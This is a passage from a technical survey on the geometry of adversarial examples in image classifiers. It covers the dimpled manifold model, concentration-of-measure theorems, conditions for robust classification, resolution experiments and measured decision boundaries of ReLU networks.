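Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took these angles as support for their argument. In low codimension, the perturbations do favor perpendicular directions, but one of those directions leads straight from one circle to the other, and any sensible boundary would lie between them. In codimension 500, the perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than random vectors, so we can infer little about the boundary from their steep angle.

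### The dimpled manifold model

A tilted boundary crosses the data manifold once and moves away from it on either side. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the boundary instead runs almost parallel to the manifold everywhere, with shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side.

Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, so in some places it passes above the sheet of data. The points of one class are on the wrong side there, and training pulls the boundary down towards them. The points of the other class are already on the correct side and have little effect on it. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up in the same way. Most early adjustments therefore bring the boundary closer to the sheet, in what the paper calls the clinging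 phase. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary sinks just below the points of one class and rises just above those of the other. In this model, training also makes the score change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet, because shallow dents are then enough to separate neighbouring points with different labels.

If the model is right, the shortest perturbation leaves the manifold and looks little like the target class. Adversarial training deepens the dents in the boundary, which takes longer and can reduce accuracy because the boundary has to turn more sharply between classes. Deeper dents also lengthen the off-manifold route, so the shortest perturbation has a larger component along the manifold and begins to resemble the target class, as other researchers had observed in robust networks.

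The model also gives a geometric interpretation of an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They adversarially altered images so that one network misclassified them, then trained a second network only on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second network still classified many unaltered images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary lies ε below a cat picture, and the attack moves the picture down by 2ε. The second network is trained to label the altered picture "not cat", and its boundary settles ε above that picture, where the first boundary was. The original picture is therefore on the cat side again.

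Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel observed both phases directly in small examples, with data on a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. The boundary of a two-layer network moved close to the data within a few training passes and then developed dents. For CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary of a large network. This distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training began, and the boundary can be close to the data without running parallel to it.

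To test the direction of the perturbations, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Varying each number slightly gives the directions of the surface around an image. The lists had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel then ran one attack freely, one restricted to off-manifold changes and one restricted to on-manifold changes. The table gives the average Euclidean length needed. The last column applies the earlier formula for random subspaces, r√(n/m), to show how long the on-manifold change would be if a flat boundary had no particular orientation relative to the manifold:

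| Images | Free | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

These figures rule out an upright boundary, for which the on-manifold attack would succeed at the same length as the free one. They are much weaker evidence that training creates especially steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, because the on-manifold change is longer than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it is about half the length expected by chance, and the paper suggests that this is because even a linear classifier can tell the digits apart.

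The estimated manifold is also coarse compared with the perturbations. The average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 from its reconstruction, or 26 times the length of the free attack. The paper's reported mean squared error implies a smaller gap of about 0.55, which is still longer than the attack. The manifold's directions may still be roughly right, but the images do not lie on it at this scale.

A noisy appearance is also not good evidence that a perturbation is off-manifold. According to the paper, max-norm attacks enlarge every tiny pixel change to the same size, which makes the perturbation look like random static. Euclidean attacks on the same kinds of images concentrate their changes around the object's outline.

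### Proofs for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues found a simpler source of steep off-manifold gradients, the random initial weights. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and trained only that layer's weights. Each training step changes a unit's weight vector by a linear combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace through the origin, so does the change. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

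This leftover part makes the score sensitive to changes that never occur in the data. If the network starts from standard weights, a share a of its units is active and the codimension is c, the off-manifold gradient very likely has length at least √(ac/2n). With half the units active and the codimension of 2,856 given above for CIFAR-10, that is 0.48. Training effectively stops once the scores of the least certain training points reach about the square of log n, while the length of an input grows as √n. So as n increases, the change needed to flip such a point becomes small compared with the length of the point itself. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single off-manifold direction can flip every input in the subspace, with only the length of the step differing between inputs.

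The theorem is about growth with dimension and is of little use at the size of real images. It requires the codimension to be much larger than the number of hidden units, and a codimension of 2,856 allows at most eight hidden units. If the score is 1 and a quarter of the units are active with the required sign, the theorem guarantees a perturbation no longer than 47, which is about twice the distance between two random points in the box of CIFAR-10 images. The proof also covers only flat subspaces, and Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

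They also analysed two remedies that the mechanism suggests. Smaller starting weights make the leftover part smaller, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it a little at every step. In their small examples, either change turned the boundary until it was nearly perpendicular to the data. They then trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for off-manifold and free attacks, but made almost no difference to on-manifold attacks.

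Haldar and colleagues, in their paper on the dimension gap, objected that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. Under the usual losses, a network trained indefinitely approaches a solution whose weight vectors are combinations of the training inputs, with no perpendicular part. They proposed another mechanism that still applies in this limit. In their model, the data form several clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in every direction, including directions that carry no other information. The network learns to use the offsets, and an attacker can imitate them. They proved that the off-manifold change needed to alter the classification, measured in the max norm, shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. Because the offsets give the data slight variance in the extra directions, this mechanism resembles boundary tilting more than it resembles leftover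 weights.

They tested the effect of codimension by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which preserves all the distances between images. A border three pixels wide raises the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,156. Smaller attacks succeeded as the border grew, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. As the resolution rose, the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but the networks became more vulnerable to max-norm attacks. The same max norm allows a Euclidean change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of codimension from that of the larger change.

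### Errors along the manifold

An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image, so a large enough test set would include errors like it. The paper on the dimpled manifold model cites a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele for the view that such examples are ordinary generalisation errors. Off-manifold examples can exist even if the classifier labels every natural image correctly, as in the experiments with circles and planes.

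The evidence suggests that adversarial examples occur both on and off the data manifold. In the theorem of Haldar and colleagues, the bound on the Euclidean length of an on-manifold attack is comparable to the off-manifold bound or somewhat smaller. The off-manifold attack becomes arbitrarily small only in the max norm. Networks trained to separate concentric spheres misclassify some points on the spheres themselves, though Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute that result to sparse training data.

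For CIFAR-10, the average on-manifold attack in the table above is 1.87 long, only slightly more than the 1.74 that the usual max-norm limit allows. Off-manifold changes are therefore the smallest that fool an ordinary network, but removing them would not make it safe at that limit. Some on-manifold changes may also alter the true label. In examples from Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, the attack shortens and colours an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird, and adds a loop to a 7 to make a 9.

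The division between on-manifold and off-manifold changes also depends on how the manifold is estimated. An autoencoder that encodes each input with more numbers produces a surface with more dimensions, so some changes that were off-manifold become on-manifold. The measured share of each kind therefore depends on both the classifier and the autoencoder.

### Telling a tilt from a dimple

The two models look alike near where the boundary crosses the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel note that zooming in between two data points in their two-dimensional experiment reveals the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. The models differ over longer distances. If a flat boundary is tilted by θ from the perpendicular to a flat sheet, an input at distance x from the crossing line, measured along the sheet, is x/tan θ from the boundary in the perpendicular direction, so the ratio of the two distances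 is the same for every input. With a dimpled boundary, the perpendicular distance is the depth of the local dent, which need not grow as the other class gets farther away. Averages like those in the table cannot distinguish the two shapes, but plotting one distance against the other for many images would.

The two effects should also appear at different times. A tilt caused by overfitting should appear late, when the classifier starts to fit the last difficult training points, whereas clinging should appear first, before the classifier gets most of the labels right. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell early, which favours clinging, although the distance was already short at the start.

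Directions in which the data do not vary at all provide another test. The support vector machines gave these directions no weight, so overfitting alone would leave the boundary upright there. But a network with random starting weights can be vulnerable in these directions from the beginning. If smaller starting weights removed most of a large image network's off-manifold weakness without reducing its accuracy, as they did in the small examples, neither overfitting nor a need for shallow dents would be the main cause of that weakness. The grey borders come close to such a test, but the networks in that experiment were convolutional, so they applied the same weights to the border as to the digit. A weakness in the border could therefore come from weights learned on the strokes.

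## Must every classifier have errors close to most inputs?

Small margins can come from the input space itself, as well as from the way training shapes the boundary. Several theorems from 2018 show that if inputs are spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional space, any classifier with a modest error rate has an error close to almost every input, however it was designed or trained. The proofs are correct, but photographs do not meet this condition, so it remains open whether image classifiers must have errors close to most inputs.

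### Caps on a sphere

By the earlier argument about squared cosines, a typical coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has size about 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Almost all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Expanding the southern hemisphere to include every point within 0.1 of it adds only a thin strip in three dimensions, but almost the whole northern hemisphere in thousands of dimensions.

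The same is true of any set that covers half the sphere, even one made of scattered fragments. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap, the round piece that a flat cut slices off, has the fewest points nearby of all sets that cover the same share of the sphere. A hemisphere is the cap that covers half, so any other set of that size has at least as many points within 0.1 of it as a hemisphere does. This is an example of concentration of measure, where almost all points lie close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability.

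Now suppose that a classifier's errors cover 1% of the sphere. On average, they are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. The cap therefore starts only about 2.326/√n above the equator, where most of the points are. The table measures distances along the surface:

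| Dimensions | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of a hemisphere | Average distance to a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.37 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.23 |
| 500 | 98.7% | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 99.999998% | 0.04 |

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this reasoning on an artificial problem. In 500 dimensions, one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The ideal boundary is a third sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from every input.

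"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network then labelled 20 million new points, half from each sphere, without error. An attack then searched for errors by moving points only along their own sphere, so that their true labels never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

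These errors lie on the data manifold, but random sampling almost never produces them. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same design on inputs with 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They proved that if a classifier has an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

This limit has the same form as the noise formula, with 1/√n in place of the noise level. For an error rate of 1% and n = 500, the limit is 2.326/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in 10 million points, it is 0.23, which is consistent with the measured 0.18. Doubling the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

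Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. So on this problem, a better design can move the errors away from the inputs only by removing most of the errors.

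One of the designs also shows how a very accurate network can keep a few errors. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It makes no errors exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, the network learned such coefficients and had no adversarial examples at all. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.)

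The wrong coefficients rarely cause errors on random points because each squared coordinate is tiny, so the sum depends mainly on the average coefficient, and values that are too high offset values that are too low. But an attacker can move a point on the inner sphere towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1 until the sum exceeds 1. Further training may not help. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with perfect coefficients, and after 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors, although the average loss had fallen.

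### Cubes and other concentrated spaces

The possible images of a given size fill a cube, for which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves a similar result. If a set fills at least half of the cube, then the share of the cube's volume more than a Euclidean distance ε from it is at most

exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.) This share does not depend on the number of dimensions. For ε = 1 it is 0.7%, even in the cube that contains CIFAR-10 images, where two random points are typically 22.6 apart.

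For a classifier, this applies to any label that fills at most half of the cube, which is every label except possibly one. The other labels together fill at least half, so nearly every point of the cube is within ε of a point with one of those labels. The chance that a random image from the first label's class is correctly labelled and has no adversarial example within ε is therefore at most U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1.

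For an evenly spread class, at most 7 images in a million are safe from changes of length ε = 1.74, the longest that the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows. The theorem is much weaker for the max norm, where the same formula at ε = 8/255 gives a value above 1 and so doesn't limit the share of safe images.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated space. Suppose that for any set containing at least half of the probability, all but 0.5% of the probability lies within a distance b of the set. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. If at least half of the inputs were more than b from every error, then all but 0.5% of inputs would be within b of that group. Because errors make up 1% of inputs, some of them would be within b of the group, which is a contradiction. So more than half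 of the inputs are within b of an error. All but 0.5% of inputs are within b of this majority, and therefore within 2b of an error.

Many standard distributions concentrate in this way, including Gaussians and lists of independent values. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculated the effect for random strings of n bits. If a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to turn half of all strings into errors, and 2.34√n bits is enough for 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 bits.

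An error close to an input may still be hard to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for some concentrated distributions, an attacker can find such errors in polynomial time, so the computation needed does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The theorems don't all mean the same thing by an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions. Write h for the classifier's label, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one:

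| Definition | Condition | Bits to change in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 50 |
| True error | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 2 |
| Departure from the original label | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 47 |

The three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Researchers usually assume both for images. In other settings the definitions can differ greatly, as Diochnos and colleagues showed with rules that label a string 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits, while the classifier checks the same 4 and 96 others. The last column gives the average number of bits one must change in a random string. The classifier answers 1 only if all 100 bits are 1, and about half of them already are. Setting the 4 shared bits to 1 is enough to produce a true error, because the true label is then 1 but the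 classifier still answers 0.

A perfect classifier has no true errors, but it can still have adversarial examples under the other two definitions, because its prediction changes wherever the true label does. The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues are about true errors, so they apply only to classifiers that make some. The cube theorem is about predictions that differ from the original label, so it covers perfect classifiers too, though for them such a difference is not a fault. If several classes filled the cube, most images would be a short step from an image of another class, and a correct classifier would have to change its prediction there.

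### Whether images are spread out enough

The cube theorem is very sensitive to the density U. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 1.74, it can show that images are vulnerable only if U is below about 150,000. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a box with each side one brightness step shorter than the cube's. Its density is (255/254)^3072, or about 175,000, which is already above the limit. Images in this class may still be vulnerable, but the theorem can't show it.

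Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a version of their theorem could hold for handwritten digits. They looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is as far as possible from the others. A half-space along the direction of greatest variation is at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, the estimate was 5.0, though Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller. A classifier with a 1% error rate on MNIST therefore need not have errors as close as those of the ordinary network.

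The two CIFAR-10 networks that Paiton and colleagues compared allow a similar check. If images filled the cube evenly, the isoperimetric inequality would limit how many could stay correctly labelled under Euclidean changes of up to 0.5:

| Network | Error rate on unaltered images | Limit for evenly spread images | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.75% | 66% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.17% | 53% | 65.4% |

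The ordinary network falls far short of the limit, so concentration could not fully explain its weakness even if the images were evenly spread. The adversarially trained network exceeds the limit, although a stronger attack might lower its figure. It makes about twice as many errors on unaltered images as the ordinary network, yet its errors are farther from most images. On the concentric spheres, however, a classifier could move its errors farther away only by making fewer of them.

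The number of dimensions alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 coordinates, with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this partly to neighbouring pixels being less alike in CIFAR-10 pictures, which makes each class more spread out and the theoretical limit on robustness stricter. It calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the size of the perturbations, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

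### Conditions for a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, started from the other end and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Suppose that at most a share δ of inputs have an error within a Euclidean distance ε. Then at least one class must be localized, meaning that all but a share δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most Ce^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier gives to that class. (Pal and colleagues call this property "concentration", but it is different from concentration of measure. "Localization" is the term of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.)

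In the proof, an input with no error within ε lies at least ε inside its region. As noted earlier, shrinking a high-dimensional shape even slightly removes almost all of its volume. For nearly all of a class to have no error within ε, it would have to lie in the small volume that remains. With ε = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions, the factor e^(−nε) is about 5 in 100 trillion.

Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. Under their conditions, each class has a small set that contains all but a fraction δ of the class, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then give each class's label to every point within ε of its set, with some adjustment where these zones overlap, and fail on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs.

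One of their examples shows why the earlier theorems do not cover such data. On a sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of the north pole, and all distances from the pole up to 0.1 are equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so in high dimensions nearly all of it is close to the equator. A flat cut along the edge of the first class separates the two perfectly. A step of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second. The inevitability theorem does not apply because the density of the first class grows without limit towards the pole.

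Robustness also depends on how close the classes come to each other. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) studies limits that hold for every classifier, even one with no errors on unaltered inputs. Suppose an attacker can move any image by a distance of up to ε. If two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of the two images. The more images can be paired this way, the more errors every classifier must make under attack.

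In standard datasets, such close pairs are very rare. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The last column gives half of the smallest distance, which is the largest change that cannot bring two such images together:

| Images | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
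|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two datasets also contain a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, which the distances leave out.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. After a change of less than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

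This classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, and a training set is only a sample. A new picture of a cat can be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat, a problem that *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls misalignment. Separation is also easy to achieve in the max norm, because two photographs are far apart if they differ strongly in even one of their thousands of values. Most images would probably still be well separated if their labels were assigned at random. The distances rule out close pairs as the obstacle to robustness, but a network may still be unable to learn a robust classifier from the available images. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy when the perturbations used in training were less than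 a fifth as large as the class separation would allow.

Human vision is another reason to think that robust classification of images is possible. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise natural images very well, though imperfectly, even after small Euclidean changes. This is partly true by definition, because researchers rely on human judgement to decide whether a change has altered the true label. Still, it means that photographs have at least one useful labelling that small changes rarely alter.

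Any one person's robustness is harder to measure, because no one can follow gradients through a person's visual system to search for the nearest error. Diochnos and colleagues mention an experiment that looked for altered images that might fool people given little time to answer. The images were confusing enough that "I do not know" would have been a plausible response.

Certified classifiers give firmer evidence. For 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, the LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues provably gives no wrong label within a distance of 0.42. So not every classifier has errors that close to most images.

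### The same pictures at four resolutions

Researchers have also tried to estimate how concentrated real datasets are, and *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys this work. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, these estimates covered only small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their own resolution study used three sets of larger images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

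They first measured localization. For each class, they drew a box around all of its images, with sides along the directions of greatest variation, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. A typical side of the box then has length e^(−λ). The table shows how λ changed as the pictures went from 32 to 96 pixels a side:

| Images | Average class | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 to 2.91 | 0.43 to 2.31 |
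| Food-30 | 0.82 to 2.27 | 0.65 to 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 to 2.70 | 1.17 to 2.46 |

As the number of dimensions grew, the typical side for an average VegSeed class shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The classes therefore became more localized, the opposite of what the inevitability theorems require. But the whole dataset shares most of this localization, so it does little to separate the classes. The class-specific part is the difference between the two columns, which rose from 0.37 to 0.60 for VegSeed and from 0.11 to 0.24 for ResynthDB.

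Part of the rise in λ may come from the method, because the narrowest sides of the box come out too short when the number of images barely exceeds n, the number of dimensions. At 96 pixels a side, n is 27,648. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than n images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered the originals until each class had at least 30,000.

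Even so, λ is far too high for the cube theorem to apply. The theorem can guarantee adversarial examples only if π times the mean squared change per value is roughly as large as λ. For VegSeed at 64 pixels a side, the average λ is 1.82, so each value would have to change by about 0.76, three quarters of the full brightness range. A typical change of only 0.026 was enough to fool the most robust network.

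They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four network designs and four ways of training or defending them. The defences were adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoising step. They attacked every network and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The next table converts their results for the most robust network at each resolution into a typical change per value, in brightness steps, and a total Euclidean length:

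| Images and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, steps per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, total length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, steps per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, total length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB, steps per value | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, total length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

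The change per value falls in every dataset, which is the trend reported earlier. But the total length more than doubles for Food-30 and rises by more than half for VegSeed, so the boundary is farther from the images at 400 pixels than at 64. Both can happen because the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if the change per value had stayed the same, and it grew by less than that.

The total length shows no clear trend for ResynthDB. The most robust network at 400 pixels also resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before classifying it. If the attack acted on the resized pictures, the last length in the table would be 0.70 instead of 1.25.

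Networks without a defence had much smaller margins, and whether these grew or shrank depended on the task. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the margin rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on Food-30 but fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on ResynthDB. The ResynthDB task, telling image generators apart, may depend on faint clues that small changes can reverse more easily.

These lengths also show that the images are far from filling the cube evenly. If they did, a change of length 0.51 would be enough to fool any classifier on 90% of the images in every class that takes up at most half of the cube. All the lengths in the table are greater than that, although a better attack might shorten them.

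Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They proved that in a cube with bounded class densities, where every label fills at least a fixed share of the volume, the extra length these attacks need becomes negligible compared with the total as the number of dimensions grows. In the experiments, reaching a chosen label took on average 2.0 times the length of an unrestricted attack for VegSeed at 64 pixels and 1.5 times at 400. Over the same range, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Food-30 but rose from 1.9 to 2.0 for ResynthDB. The VegSeed and Food-30 results match the direction of the theorem. But they only weakly support its explanation, because the theorem assumes that class densities stay bounded as resolution rises, and the localization measurements suggest that they grow exponentially.

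## What the boundaries of deep networks look like when measured

Researchers have searched directly for the decision boundaries of real networks, because the theorems about unavoidable errors do not show where those boundaries are. Near a typical image, they find that the boundary is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. It is also close to the image in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions, which is evidence against an early idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

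### Linear pieces and flat facets

Because ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for any input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies the input by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so every score is linear. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a piece of the input space with flat sides. Within a piece, the difference between two scores is also linear, so any boundary there is a flat facet, part of a hyperplane. Where two neighbouring pieces meet, a unit's weighted sum is zero, so both pieces give the same scores and the facets join without a gap, usually at an angle.

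*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a small example of a network that takes a person's age a and income s, in thousands of dollars, and has two outputs, ReLU(−1.7a + s + 3) and ReLU(2a − 1.3s + 3). Along the straight line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the first weighted sum rises from −1 to 2, so its unit switches on a third of the way along. The second falls from 4 to −2, so its unit switches off two thirds of the way along. The line therefore crosses three linear pieces. If the outputs were scores for two labels, they would tie in the middle piece, at age 25.6 and an income of $41,100. The boundary in that piece is the line 3.7a = 2.3s.

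Their program, ExactLine, does the same for full-sized networks. It finds every point on a line where a first-layer unit switches, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each stretch between those points. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an all-black image to a test image crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average.

### Estimating a margin with DeepFool

With so many pieces, checking every facet for the one nearest to an image is impractical, so DeepFool repeatedly steps to a flat approximation of the boundary. With two labels, each step is

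−f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score difference at the current point. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, and one step reaches the nearest boundary point exactly.

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin, with f(x) = ‖x‖² − 4. If the search starts 5 units from the centre, successive steps bring it to 2.9, 2.14 and 2.005 units from the centre, so the estimate quickly approaches the true margin of 3. If it starts inside the circle, 1 unit from the centre, the first step is 1.5 units long and overshoots the boundary, ending 2.5 units from the centre. The label has changed, so the search stops with an estimate of 1.5, although the true margin is 1.

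Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses. The table compares their estimates with those of the 2013 search method and the fast gradient sign method. Each figure is the average length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image vector:

| Network and images | DeepFool | 2013 method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
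| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

The first two methods agree fairly well, although both give only upper bounds. The fast gradient sign method needs changes 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's. If the boundary were flat and the weights followed a bell curve, using only the signs of the gradient would make the change 25% longer. Part of the remaining gap arises because the comparison used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. The rest suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the whole route to the boundary.

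### The pieces between an image and its adversarial example

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by treating a network as nearly linear around each input. In the strictest form of this explanation, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by drawing lines from images to adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many pieces, and tended to cross modestly more per unit of distance than lines in random directions. In one set of ordinary networks, the median ratio of the adversarial crossing rate to the random one was 1.36, and for a quarter of the lines the ratio was 0.99 or lower.

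This refutes the strict form, but a surface with many facets can still be nearly flat, because flatness depends more on the angles between the facets than on their number. If a flat sheet breaks into a thousand facets and each tilts by a fraction of a degree in a random direction, the sheet as a whole hardly changes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared a network's gradient at the original image with its gradient in each linear piece along the line from that image to an adversarial example. The average error, weighted by the length of each piece, was more than 250%, so the linear approximation at the image does not describe the network well all the way to the adversarial example.

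However, this error combines changes in the gradient's direction with changes in its length, and only the direction affects the shape of the boundary. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without turning would have an error of 250%, yet the surfaces of equal score would remain flat. The result therefore shows that estimates of the distance to the boundary based on the first gradient can be badly wrong, but it does not show how much the boundary bends. A weaker form of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about adding up small changes can still hold, since it only requires most of those changes to keep moving the score in the same direction.

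Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or whether robustness leads to fewer pieces.

### Curvature and its sign

How a surface bends at a point can be measured in any direction along it. A plane containing that direction and the perpendicular to the surface cuts the surface in a curve, whose curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits it at that point. A surface in n dimensions has n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions along it, called principal directions, each with its own curvature. The mean curvature is the average of these curvatures.

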